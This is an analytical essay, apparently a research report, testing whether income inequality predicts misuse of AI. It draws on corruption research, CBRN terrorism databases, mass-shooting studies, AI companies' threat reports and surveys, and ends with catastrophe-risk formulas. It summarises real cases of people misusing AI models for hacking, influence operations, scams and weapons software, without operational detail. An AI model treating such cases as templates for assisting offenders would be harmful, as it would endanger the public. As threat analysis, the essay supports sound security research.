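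This supports the idea that equality leads to honest government, but it is most directly evidence about schooling. Uslaner and Rothstein also emphasise that building schools for everyone required an effective state. If effective states in the nineteenth century produced schooling, more equal incomes and honest officials, then the association between equality and honest government overstates the effect of either on the other.

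Other research, including a 1998 study by the economists Sanjeev Gupta, Hamid Davoodi and Rosa Alonso-Terme, finds that corruption increases inequality. They suggested that corruption helps rich people avoid taxes and diverts public spending away from the poor. In Russia, for example, the government handed valuable stakes in oil and metals companies to well-connected bankers at low prices in 1995 and 1996, which created several of the country's largest fortunes. In a 2007 study, Alberto Chong and Mark Gradstein found evidence that causation runs in both directions.

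Corruption is therefore probably both a mediator and a confounder. Under the assumptions of the example, the effect of inequality on misuse would be between 0.10 and 0.30, and current research isn't precise enough to narrow that range much.

### Countries that could separate the two

The Nordic countries have fairly equal incomes and some of the lowest corruption in the world. People often cite them as evidence that equality makes societies safer, but low corruption would also predict little misuse there. Comparing Denmark with Brazil can't separate the two explanations either, because Brazil has both much more inequality and much more corruption.

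It is more useful to compare countries where inequality and corruption do not go together. The table gives some examples, based on World Bank Gini coefficients and Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index.

| | Less corrupt | More corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| **More equal** | Denmark, Finland, Norway | Ukraine, Belarus, Moldova |
| **Less equal** | Uruguay, Chile, Botswana | Brazil, South Africa, Honduras |

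Botswana's Gini is above 50 on the 100-point scale, but its corruption score is better than those of several European Union members. Ukraine's Gini is about half as high as Botswana's, but its corruption score is much worse than Botswana's.

For cybercrime, these countries fit the corruption explanation better. Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova are all in the top 15 of the World Cybercrime Index, while Uruguay, Chile and Botswana are not. Links with Russia and the index's shortage of Latin American and African experts could also explain this difference.

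Homicide fits inequality better than it fits corruption. Uruguay is one of the least corrupt countries in Latin America, but in recent years it has had more than 10 homicides per 100,000 people a year, compared with fewer than 3 in Belarus. An honest government can apparently fail to prevent violence between its citizens, while an authoritarian one can suppress it despite having corrupt officials. The relative importance of inequality and corruption may therefore depend on the type of harm, which makes homicide an even weaker guide to the misuse of AI.

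A full study would include every country rather than six chosen to make a point. Its precision would depend on how strongly inequality and corruption are correlated in the sample. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of each estimate is about 15% larger than if the two were uncorrelated, and with a correlation of 0.9 it is about 2.3 times as large. Countries such as Botswana and Belarus help because they lower that correlation. Even with them, the study could only show which factor is associated with misuse when the other is held constant, not whether inequality causes corruption or corruption causes inequality.

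The order in which countries changed is better evidence of the direction of causation. Sweden reformed a corrupt administration in the mid-nineteenth century, when wealth was still highly concentrated, and its incomes became much more equal only in the twentieth. But farmland was more widely owned than other wealth, so the case doesn't rule out Uslaner and Rothstein's account. Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with the view that honest government requires equality. It set up an independent commission against corruption in 1974 and greatly reduced bribery, while its income inequality remained high and later increased.

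## Who has the skill for mass-casualty attacks

A government can train its own hackers and weapons scientists, but private attackers have to find or learn skills that most murderers and thieves don't need. If the people capable of killing on a large scale come from a different part of society than most murderers, income inequality could predict a country's murders and still predict its worst attacks poorly.

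Researchers have studied who has the skill for mass-casualty attacks mainly through terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a database of 517 CBRN events between 1990 and 2017. It covers both plots and attacks by groups and individuals with an ideological motive. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes an expanded version with 593 events up to 2024.

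### A small and uneven record

Of the 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. In the rest, the plotters gave up or the authorities stopped them. Binder could confirm deaths from the weapon in only 65 attacks. The known total is 546 deaths in 35 years, or about 16 a year, which is a tiny share of all deaths from terrorism. The true figure is probably higher.

Some people clearly wanted to kill more. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recounts that in May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using such weapons on large numbers of American civilians. Islamists were behind 199 of the 593 events, more than any other ideological category, but only 70 of those were attacks. Binder concludes that the people who pursue these weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National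 Defense University, points out that an attacker who obtains a dangerous material may still be unable to do much harm with it. Lack of skill may lead attackers to switch to conventional weapons rather than give up. Binder counts 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in at least 12 cases they went on to plan a conventional attack.

The United States had 49 attacks, Iraq 42, Japan 27 and China 23. Colombia, with nine, was the only country in the top ten from Latin America or southern Africa, despite the high inequality in both regions. But this ranking depends heavily on a few groups. Japan is near the top largely because of one cult, and Iraq because of al-Qaeda in Iraq and its successor, Islamic State. The Chinese government attributed 22 events in 1998 to a single group. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an insurgency. The ranking is therefore better evidence of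 where a few armed groups operated than of which societies produce attackers.

### The countries and groups involved

Tishler (2013), in *C, B, R, or N*, describes two studies in which Kate Ivanova and Todd Sandler compared countries using incidents from 1988 to 2004, excluding hoaxes and purely criminal attacks. The 2006 study used negative binomial regression, as Krieger and Meierrieks did for terrorism in general. It linked democracy, a strong rule of law and higher income per person to more CBRN incidents, and honest government to fewer. All four coefficients were strongly significant, but they differed in practical importance. In the 2007 study, past incidents had a larger effect than any other variable, perhaps because a group that has already carried out one attack needs fewer resources for the next.

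These results give little support to the idea that inequality leads to such attacks. Rich democracies with a strong rule of law tend to have relatively even incomes, so those three results suggest more incidents in more equal countries. The result for corruption suggests the opposite.

However, Ivanova and Sandler studied the countries where incidents took place, and the attackers may have worked from elsewhere. *Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, 2012) studied the organisations. It found that groups were more likely to seek CBRN weapons if they had alliances with other groups and if their home country was authoritarian but well connected to the rest of the world. The two papers' findings could both be right if such groups tend to form under authoritarian governments and attack people in democracies. Tishler reports that Asal and colleagues found no clear effect from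 a home country's technological development, measured by energy use per person.

Differences in reporting could also explain part of the link with democracy. Binder describes a companion database of 541 individuals who used or tried to use CBRN weapons, 187 of whom operated in the United States. Binder thinks the most likely reason for the large American share is that American courts publish more than courts elsewhere.

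*Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014) covers 580 violent organisations from 1998 to 2007. Groups that had killed more people, or had more allies or rivals, were more likely to pursue or use chemical weapons. Groups from richer countries began their efforts sooner. But groups used or tried to use chemical weapons in only 0.44% of the yearly observations, and biological weapons in one observation, so the results depend on a few groups.

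Later findings on wealth conflict. Among 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012, the estimated probability of CBRN activity was about 26 percentage points higher for groups from the richest home country than for those from the poorest. But in models of a different dataset, covering 1990 to 2016, wealth and type of government played almost no role. Findings on religion conflict too. Asal and colleagues found no significant link between religious ideology and the pursuit of CBRN weapons, whereas *Islamic Extremism and CBRN Terrorism* lists an Islamic ideology among the three strongest predictors, along with acting as an individual and living in a country with little ethnic diversity.

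None of these models appears to include the Gini coefficient, so researchers have tested several other explanations of CBRN terrorism but not inequality.

The choice of incidents also affects how skilled the offenders seem. Tishler's own sample of 1,431 incidents includes hoaxes, and 57% are biological, compared with 22% of the events in Binder's data. A hoaxer who posts a harmless powder needs no scientific training, so a database with many hoaxes measures willingness to frighten people more than ability to kill them.

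### How educated the attackers were

People who use CBRN weapons appear to be much better educated than ordinary criminals. Ackerman and colleagues identified 426 individuals and established the education level of 74. Of these, 73% had at least some higher education and 45% had started a postgraduate degree. In Binder's later data, 105 of the 148 people whose education is known, or 71%, had at least some higher education. Medicine, including pharmacology, was the most common field.

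But Binder's figures leave out 393 people whose education is unknown. The true share with higher education could be anywhere from 19% (105 of 541), if none of them had any, to 92% (498 of 541), if all of them did. The known cases may exaggerate the share, because journalists have more reason to mention the education of an attacker who is a chemist than of one who left school at 16.

The twelve deadliest individual attackers who used chemical or biological agents each killed at least five people, and together they killed 203. All had criminal rather than ideological motives, and Binder knows of only one with an advanced education. So someone can kill several people with such an agent without being an expert.

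Binder also describes a new database of 71 purely criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. They caused at least 64 deaths, or 0.9 per event, about the same as the ideological events. Many of the offenders were insiders, and some harmed the public in order to hurt an employer or a business rival. Their grievance was about a workplace rather than how their country distributes income. Sophisticated biological weapons were extremely rare and appeared only in criminal cases involving insiders. For such weapons, access to a laboratory may matter as much as education.

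### Three attacks

In March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came from a poor family, but he attracted scientists and doctors from leading universities. The five men who released the gas included a heart surgeon and physics graduates. They had given up good prospects to join, so low pay or unemployment can't explain their choice. Asahara taught that the end of the world was near, and the cult also hoped to disrupt a police raid it expected.

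In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a doctorate and a secure job at a US army laboratory in Maryland. He may have feared that his vaccine research was losing support. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a US National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

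In July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, eight with a bomb in Oslo and 69 at a youth camp run by the Labour Party, which he blamed for Muslim immigration. He grew up in a prosperous part of Oslo and never finished secondary school. He made up for his lack of training by preparing for years. Someone struggling to pay the rent could hardly have done that.

According to the OECD, the Gini coefficient after taxes and transfers was about 0.32 in Japan in the mid-1990s, 0.36 in the United States around 2000 and 0.25 in Norway in 2011. Japan was close to the average for rich countries, the United States was well above it, and Norway was one of the most equal countries in the world.

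Norway's case proves that a very equal country can produce a mass killer, but three cases can't refute a claim about rates. Suppose 30% of the people capable of such an attack live in unequal countries. If inequality has no effect, the probability that exactly one of three attacks comes from an unequal country is:

3 × 0.3 × 0.7² ≈ 44%

If inequality doubles the rate of attacks, unequal countries produce 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%, of them. The probability of exactly one in three is then:

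3 × 0.46 × 0.54² ≈ 40%

We would therefore be almost as likely to see one unequal country out of three if inequality doubled the risk as if it had no effect. These attacks are also well known because they were unusual, so they are not a random sample.

### Engineers among violent extremists

*Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2009) provides a larger sample of skilled extremists. It draws on a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Gambetta and Hertog could establish what 178 of them had studied, and 78 of those (44%) had studied engineering, several times the share among students in general.

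Suppose engineers make up 12% of graduates but 44% of violent extremists with degrees. An engineer would then be nearly six times as likely as another graduate to become a violent extremist ((0.44/0.12) / (0.56/0.88) ≈ 5.8). The risk would still be tiny. If one in 100,000 other graduates became a violent extremist, about six in 100,000 engineers would.

The pattern depends on ideology. In *Engineers of Jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog report that engineers were also overrepresented among the graduates in violent Islamist groups in Western countries. Engineers were present among right-wing extremists, though not in unusual numbers, and almost absent from violent left-wing groups. Gambetta and Hertog's 2016 book of the same name reports that social science and humanities students were prominent on the extreme left.

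Gambetta and Hertog rejected the idea that armed groups simply recruit engineers for their technical skills when Good Authority, a political science website, raised it as an objection. The absence of engineers from left-wing groups also counts against the idea, because those groups built bombs too and should have wanted the same skills.

Gambetta and Hertog's main economic explanation is frustrated expectations. In many Muslim countries, engineering was a prestigious subject that attracted ambitious students, but from the 1970s on, weak economies failed to provide the careers these students had expected. This is a form of relative deprivation. Evidence from Saudi Arabia supports the explanation, since engineers there had better job prospects and were not overrepresented among extremists.

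Frustrated expectations can't be the whole explanation, because engineers were also overrepresented in Western countries, where they had better prospects. According to Reading Religion's review of *Engineers of Jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog argue that the movement's core came from "would-be elites" rather than the poor, but that radical Islam also appealed to people outside struggling economies. They therefore also propose that engineering and radical Islamism both attract people who prefer order and clear answers. This psychological explanation is harder to test, because researchers seldom have personality data from before someone became an extremist.

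Even if frustrated expectations were the main cause, the Gini coefficient would be a poor measure of them. The five people in the earlier example have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, which gives a Gini of 0.40. If the highest earner is an engineer whose income falls to 60 in a recession while the others' incomes stay the same, the Gini drops to 0.30. Inequality has fallen, but the engineer has lost 40% of their income and has more reason to feel cheated.

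### Skill as a filter

Inequality could increase ordinary violence without increasing attacks that require rare skills. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 100,000 have the skill for a sophisticated attack. One adult in a million wants to commit mass murder, and this rate is the same among those with and without the skill. On average, ten adults would have the motive, but only 0.1 would have both the motive and the skill.

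Suppose rising inequality doubles the share of people without the skill who have the motive. The expected number of people with the motive rises from 10 to 19.9. Attacks that anyone could carry out would roughly double, but sophisticated attacks would not increase unless a technology such as AI gave more people the skill.

Suppose instead that graduates lose their jobs, which doubles the motive only among skilled people. The expected number of people with the motive rises from 10 to 10.1, too small a change to notice in figures for ordinary violence. But the expected number with both the motive and the skill for a sophisticated attack doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. A study of homicide would miss this increase, and in the first example it would greatly overstate the risk of sophisticated attacks.

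Even with data on 50 such countries, a researcher would expect only five capable attackers before the change and ten after it. Some would never act, and police would stop others, so the comparison would rest on very few attacks.

### Mass shootings

Mass shootings can kill dozens of people but require little skill where guns are easy to obtain. If the need for skill weakens the link between inequality and mass killing, the link should be stronger for shootings than for attacks that require more skill.

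Roy Kwon and Joseph Cabrera (2019) tested this with data on 3,144 US counties from 1990 to 2015. They defined a mass shooting as a shooting that injured at least three victims. After adjusting for other county characteristics, they found more mass shootings where income inequality had grown. Like Bengio, they suggest that inequality creates anger and resentment.

Comparing counties is useful because people can obtain guns almost anywhere in the United States, so access differs much less between counties than between countries. But the study doesn't measure anger, and its definition can include shootings in which nobody died, so the result may not apply to the deadliest attacks. Mass shootings are also very rare in any one county, and an attacker may have grown up or become angry somewhere else.

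Comparisons between countries have focused on guns rather than inequality. In a 2016 study of 171 countries, the criminologist Adam Lankford counted 292 public mass shooters between 1966 and 2012. Ninety of them, or 31%, were in the United States, which had about 5% of the world's population. Countries with higher rates of gun ownership had more public mass shooters, even when the United States was excluded. National homicide rates didn't predict the number of shooters, which is another reason to doubt that ordinary murder is a good guide to mass killing.

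The economist John Lott disputed Lankford's count. Lott found many more attacks abroad, especially in countries where local news rarely reaches English-language sources, and estimated that the United States had less than 3% of the world's mass public shooters. Lankford replied that Lott had included attacks by militias and organised terrorist groups. When Lankford counted only the lone attackers in Lott's data, the American share was again about 30%.

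Most of the disagreement is therefore about which attacks to count. Lankford's definition is better for studying skill, because members of a militia can get weapons and training from their group, while someone acting alone has to find them elsewhere. Missing cases in poor countries are still a problem, because many of those countries are also very unequal. If researchers overlook lone attackers there, they could underestimate the effect of inequality and overestimate the effect of gun ownership.

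A better test would let the effect of inequality depend on how easy it is to get a gun:

effect of inequality = β₁ + β₂ × gun ownership

If inequality gives people a motive and guns give them the means, β₂ should be positive, meaning that inequality matters most where guns are common. Kwon and Cabrera's result fits this prediction but can't confirm it, because their data include no places where guns are hard to get. Lankford's data include such places, but they cover only 292 shooters in 171 countries over 47 years, so an estimate of β₂ would probably be very imprecise.

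## What records of AI misuse show about countries

AI could let untrained people commit crimes that used to require a programmer, much as a gun lets someone with little training kill many people. The companies that run AI models can often see this misuse because many offenders type their requests into the companies' own systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respectively, publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing AI. These reports often include an assessment of where those people were working, so they are the most direct evidence of which countries AI misuse comes from.

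### The published cases

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ten cases, four of which probably originated in China. Another was a marketing company in the Philippines that filled TikTok and Facebook with comments praising the country's president. The October update, also called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), added scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Three more reports followed in 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) in February, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) in July. (An influence operation tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it.)

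| OpenAI report | Cases | Apparent sources include |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | China (4), Cambodia, Iran, the Philippines, Russia |
| October 2025 | 7 | China (3), Russia, and one case covering scams from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria |
| February 2026 | 7 | Cambodia (2), China (at least 2), Russia |
| June 2026 | 2 | China (2) |
| July 2026 | 1 | Cambodia |

Google's reports name similar countries. Google found that attackers from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia were using AI in their operations in late 2025, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*.

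The longest list of AI misuse cases is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Excluding its sections on biology and on rival companies copying Claude, the report describes 32 operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table sorts them by apparent source and kind of offender.

| Apparent source | Governments, militaries and their contractors | Businesses and criminal groups | Individuals and other groups | Total |
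|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Iran | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Russia | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Mali, United Arab Emirates, Yemen (one each) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| France, Turkey (one each) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bangladesh, Kenya (one each) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unclear, or more than one country | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 7 | 5 | 32 |

Some of these cases could go elsewhere in the table. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, ran one of the Russian operations, so under the strict definition of a source country it would count as a Central African Republic case. The Chinese cases in the first column include a group of hackers who appeared to be spying but whose sponsor, if they had one, is unknown.

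Nearly two-thirds of the operations served a government or a military, so income inequality is as unlikely to explain them as it is to explain North Korea's thefts. Of the 12 private operations, six have no clear source country, and the other six came from China, Russia, France, Turkey, Bangladesh and Kenya, one from each. Because the count is the same for all six countries, there is no difference between them that a Gini coefficient could predict.

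The private cases also differ greatly. In the Chinese case, an app studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with over 4,700 invented people, whose messages Claude wrote. At least 25,000 users talked to them in two weeks. In the Bangladeshi case, one person used 29 accounts to produce fake news in favour of a political party. A theory that explains the first case as a way to make money does little to explain the second.

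A few of Anthropic's cases bear on the theories about skilled offenders. Two of the Chinese hackers were computing students at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another, so a shortage of lawful work doesn't seem to explain the student's hacking, although the job was itself in offensive hacking. In another case, an extortionist linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that were also victims. In Becker's model, an offender gives up lawful pay, but this one apparently earned money from both lawful work and crime.

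Some of the people typing the messages in the Cambodian cases may have been forced to, as many workers in scam compounds are. Some conversations in the network that OpenAI described in July 2026 mentioned detention and attempts to escape.

### Why the cases can't be turned into national rates

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. China accounts for 40% of the cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report and 28% of those in the table above. It accounts for all of the cases in OpenAI's June 2026 report, which was about Chinese operations, and none in the July 2026 report, which was about a single network in Cambodia. Because of this selection, the percentages can't show whether China's share of misuse rose or fell.

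Published records are most selective where the potential harm is greatest. Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could help someone make a weapon, but did not name the countries. It said that the people involved were working scientists, that it did not claim they intended harm, and that naming their laboratories could put them in danger. This is a good reason, but without the countries, outsiders can't compare countries on the kind of misuse that might kill the most people.

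A company also has to learn of a case before it can report it. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and the one in Bangui after a tip from investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead for the Cambodian network. Another Cambodian group sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, including that of an OpenAI investigator. Scammers who write only to people in Paraguay are much less likely to contact an OpenAI investigator by accident.

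Language affects detection and attribution. OpenAI often infers that users are in China because they write in the simplified characters used on the mainland and are active during mainland working hours. An offender who writes in English, Spanish or French could be in dozens of countries, which is one reason six of Anthropic's cases have no clear source. The companies' automatic filters probably work better in English than in languages such as Khmer, because developers have far more English text for training and testing them.

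Some misuse leaves no record with any company. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't see the requests or cut off access. OpenAI learned of a Chinese influence campaign that relied on locally run models, especially Chinese ones, only because someone involved also used ChatGPT to edit status reports. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system that can monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system uses a local model, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

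The records also place some users in the wrong country. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and both companies have found users there who disguised their location. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Offenders also steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Their requests then appear to come from the customer, who may be on another continent.

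Finally, cases differ in how much misuse they involve. In the table above, a Kenyan who wrote political posts in batches of 50 counts as much as two Iranian surveillance units with 16 accounts between them. In OpenAI's February 2026 report, a Chinese campaign with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts also counts as one case.

Even modest differences in these filters can create a large difference in published cases between countries. Suppose two countries each have 100 operations. In the first, a company detects 20% of them, traces half of those to the right country and publishes half of the traced ones, which gives 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 published cases. In the second, it detects 10%, traces a fifth of those and publishes half of the traced ones, which gives 1. The first country appears to have five times as much misuse, even though both have the same number of operations.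 If the second country is also more unequal, a researcher could conclude that inequality reduces AI misuse.

### Building a rate per user

To compare countries of different sizes, a researcher would divide the number of cases by the number of people who use AI:

misuse rate = cases traced to the country / AI users in the country

Two sources give national figures for AI use. Anthropic's Economic Index divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with average use per person scores 1. In the September 2025 edition, the United States scored 3.62, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Microsoft's AI diffusion reports estimate the share of working-age people who use generative AI. For the second half of 2025, the figure was 28.3% in the United States and 46.4% in Norway.

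Comparisons between countries can change greatly depending on whether misuse is measured per person or per unit of AI use. Suppose companies traced the same number of offenders per working-age person to the United States and Nigeria. Nigeria's rate per unit of Claude use would then be about 18 times as high, because its working-age people use Claude about one-eighteenth as much (3.62/0.2). The rate per person better measures how much misuse a society produces, while the rate per user is closer to a measure of how people behave once they have access. Neither rate measures motive alone, because people who use AI where few others do may be unusually educated, rich or technically skilled.

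If inequality itself keeps poor people offline, access is a mediator, and dividing by users would hide one way in which inequality reduces misuse.

Published cases are also too few to give reliable rates for small countries. Microsoft's percentages imply roughly 62 million AI users in the United States and 1.7 million in Norway, so a single Norwegian case would give Norway the same rate as about 37 cases would give the United States. None of the 32 operations Anthropic reported came from Norway, but this is weak evidence that Norwegians rarely misuse AI. If the expected number of published cases were 3, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Zero cases is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 per 1.7 million users, or about 110 cases among as many users as the United States has.

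The calculation can't be done for China. Nine of the 32 operations in Anthropic's records came from there, but China officially has no Claude users, and many of its actual users are counted in other countries' statistics.

AI companies could produce better figures on misuse by country than outsiders can, because published cases are a tiny fraction of the accounts they ban. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic researchers (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse in a single year, and it includes only those with enough detail to study. A company could draw a random sample of accounts from each country, have reviewers who know the local languages check them all in the same way, and publish the share that broke the rules. This would remove the differences between countries in tips and publication, but users could still disguise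 their locations, and the figures would still miss misuse of open-weight models.

### What people admit to

Surveys avoid several of these problems, because researchers know which country respondents live in and can ask about every kind of AI tool, including open-weight models. The best cross-national example concerns sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries and found that 1.8% admitted to this kind of abuse and 2.2% reported being victims of it. Some respondents admitted to it even in countries with specific laws against it.

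Ten countries are too few for a comparison of offending rates with Gini coefficients to be informative. A correlation across ten countries has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were a substantial 0.4, a study of this size would have only about a one in five chance of detecting it. With 30 countries, as in the survey of online hostility by Bor and colleagues, the chance would be about 60%.

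Another problem is that eight of the ten countries have Ginis between about 26 and 35, and only the United States and Mexico are clearly more unequal. Any relation would therefore depend heavily on those two, which differ from the others in many ways besides inequality.

The national rates are also imprecise. With about 1,600 respondents per country, a rate of 1.8% represents 29 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.5%. Two countries with measured rates of 1.3% and 2.3% might have the same true rate.

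People may also be more willing to admit to abuse in some countries than in others, just as victims differ in their willingness to report crimes to the police. Anonymous questionnaires help only if respondents believe their answers are anonymous, and trust in strangers tends to be lower where incomes are less equal. Surveys could therefore underestimate abuse most in unequal countries.

A more recent survey gives a similar overall rate but covers only the United States. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, reported in 2025 that about 2% of 1,200 respondents aged 13 to 20 said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. The two surveys can't be compared directly because the ages and questions differ.

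Sexual deepfakes are also a poor stand-in for other misuse. Making them takes almost no skill, since many apps need only a single photograph, and the motives are probably closer to sexual interest, revenge or contempt for women than to poverty or anger at the rich. Surveys about AI-assisted fraud would test the economic theories better, though fraudsters have more reason to lie.

### How much AI helps unskilled offenders

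AI can save labour for people who already have the skill to commit a crime, or it can supply the skill to people who lack it. Suppose country A has 100 skilled offenders and 200 people who would offend if they knew how, while country B has 20 and 1,000. If AI doubles what each skilled offender can do, A still produces five times as much crime as B. If AI instead gives one in ten of the unskilled people the skill they need, both countries end up with 120 offenders. Labour-saving AI therefore strengthens existing hubs of crime, while skill-supplying AI makes the number of people with a motive matter more, and inequality could affect that number.

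Until early 2026, the companies mostly reported that AI saved malicious users work. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers new abilities. Scammers mainly used ChatGPT to translate and write messages, and OpenAI estimated that people used it to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had become more productive at research, deception and writing malware. Google had not yet seen state hackers or influence operations achieve a breakthrough.

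The assessments changed quickly after that. In May, Google announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a way to attack a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. In September, Google warned that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of a nation-state (Townsend, 2026). Anthropic similarly wrote that month that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers".

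Anthropic's clearest example is a French-speaking activist who, working alone in the spring of 2026, targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. In one theft, the activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. The activist also built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people connected with a political movement. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, so the cost of using AI was no obstacle.

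However, the activist had written a program to find those keys and, with Claude's help, exploited an undocumented WordPress flaw. A complete beginner would probably not have known where to start. The case is therefore stronger evidence that one capable person can now do the work of a team than that an unskilled person can do the work of an expert.

The weapons cases are similar. According to Anthropic, the people involved used Claude to write software for hardware they already understood and had access to. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers while developing a guided rocket, but the test launch appears to have failed.

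Language is the skill that AI most clearly replaces. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria, using Claude to write messages in the local dialect and translate the replies live. Scammers also no longer need to speak a victim's language, so those in English-speaking countries such as Nigeria and Ghana may lose some of their traditional advantage in defrauding Americans.

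Guru and colleagues provide the only large dataset. They gave each of the 832 banned accounts a risk score based on the offender, the help Claude gave and the possible harm. In the year starting in March 2025, the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The offender's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

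The weak correlation between skill and risk may mean that AI is already replacing skill, but the way Anthropic chose the accounts could also have weakened it. Beginners who tried something simple and gave up probably left too little detail for the researchers to include them. Leaving out these low-skill, low-risk offenders would make skill and risk look less related than they are among all offenders. The risk score also measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. Most of the offenders (560) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which usually takes more expertise.

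Figures on software flaws give a rough idea of what has happened outside the companies' own systems. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

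Attackers may have gained from AI even though the share of flaws they exploit has remained stable, because the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 at the same share of the 2025 total. The figures don't show whether beginners are responsible for any of this increase, since experienced criminals could have exploited all of the additional flaws. They also don't measure the number of victims, since one flaw can be used against a single company or against thousands. Nor do they include the attackers' locations, so they can't show whether the increase came from more unequal countries.

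## From national averages to the risk of a catastrophe

Most misuse, such as hacking and fraud, happens often, and the harm adds up. A few kinds, such as the deliberate release of an engineered virus, could kill so many people that a single success would be a catastrophe. A link between income inequality and misuse would affect these two kinds of harm differently, so a threat model (an account of who could cause a harm, by what means and steps, and how often) has to treat them separately.

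Frequent harms are easier to model. Suppose scams cost the world $100 billion a year, and scams from one country cause a tenth of the losses. If that country halves its scams, losses fall by $5 billion. If every country cuts its scams by 30%, losses fall by $30 billion. The saving is proportional to the cut, however common scams were to begin with.

### When one attack is enough

For a catastrophic act, the important figure is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds:

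P = 1 − exp(−λ)

Here λ is the expected number of successful attempts worldwide over some period, such as a decade. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) uses a version of this formula that counts people and years. If E people each have a probability p of ending civilisation in any given year, and they act independently, civilisation survives for y years with probability (1 − p)^(Ey). When p is small, this is approximately exp(−pEy), where pEy is the expected number of successes. With 1,000 people and a 0.2% chance each per year, the probability of a catastrophe within a year is 86.49% by the exact formula and 86.47% by the approximation.

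People in different countries may have different values of p. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) handles such groups by multiplying their survival probabilities, which is equivalent to adding their contributions to λ. The table shows how two changes in those contributions would affect P. The numbers are illustrative, and no study shows that a realistic reduction in inequality would achieve either change.

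| | P when λ starts at 2 | P when λ starts at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.5% | 1.98% |
| A country that supplies a tenth of λ halves its share | 85.0% | 1.88% |
| Every country cuts its share by 30% | 75.3% | 1.39% |

A 30% cut in attackers reduces the risk by almost 30% when λ is 0.02, but by only 13% when λ is 2, because more than one attacker is then likely to succeed and stopping one often leaves another. Halving the risk would require cutting attackers by about 50% in the first case and 72% in the second.

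If λ stays at 0.02 a year, there is an even chance of a catastrophe within 35 years. A 30% cut in λ extends this to 50 years, so even a modest cut can give people 15 more years to develop vaccines and other protection.

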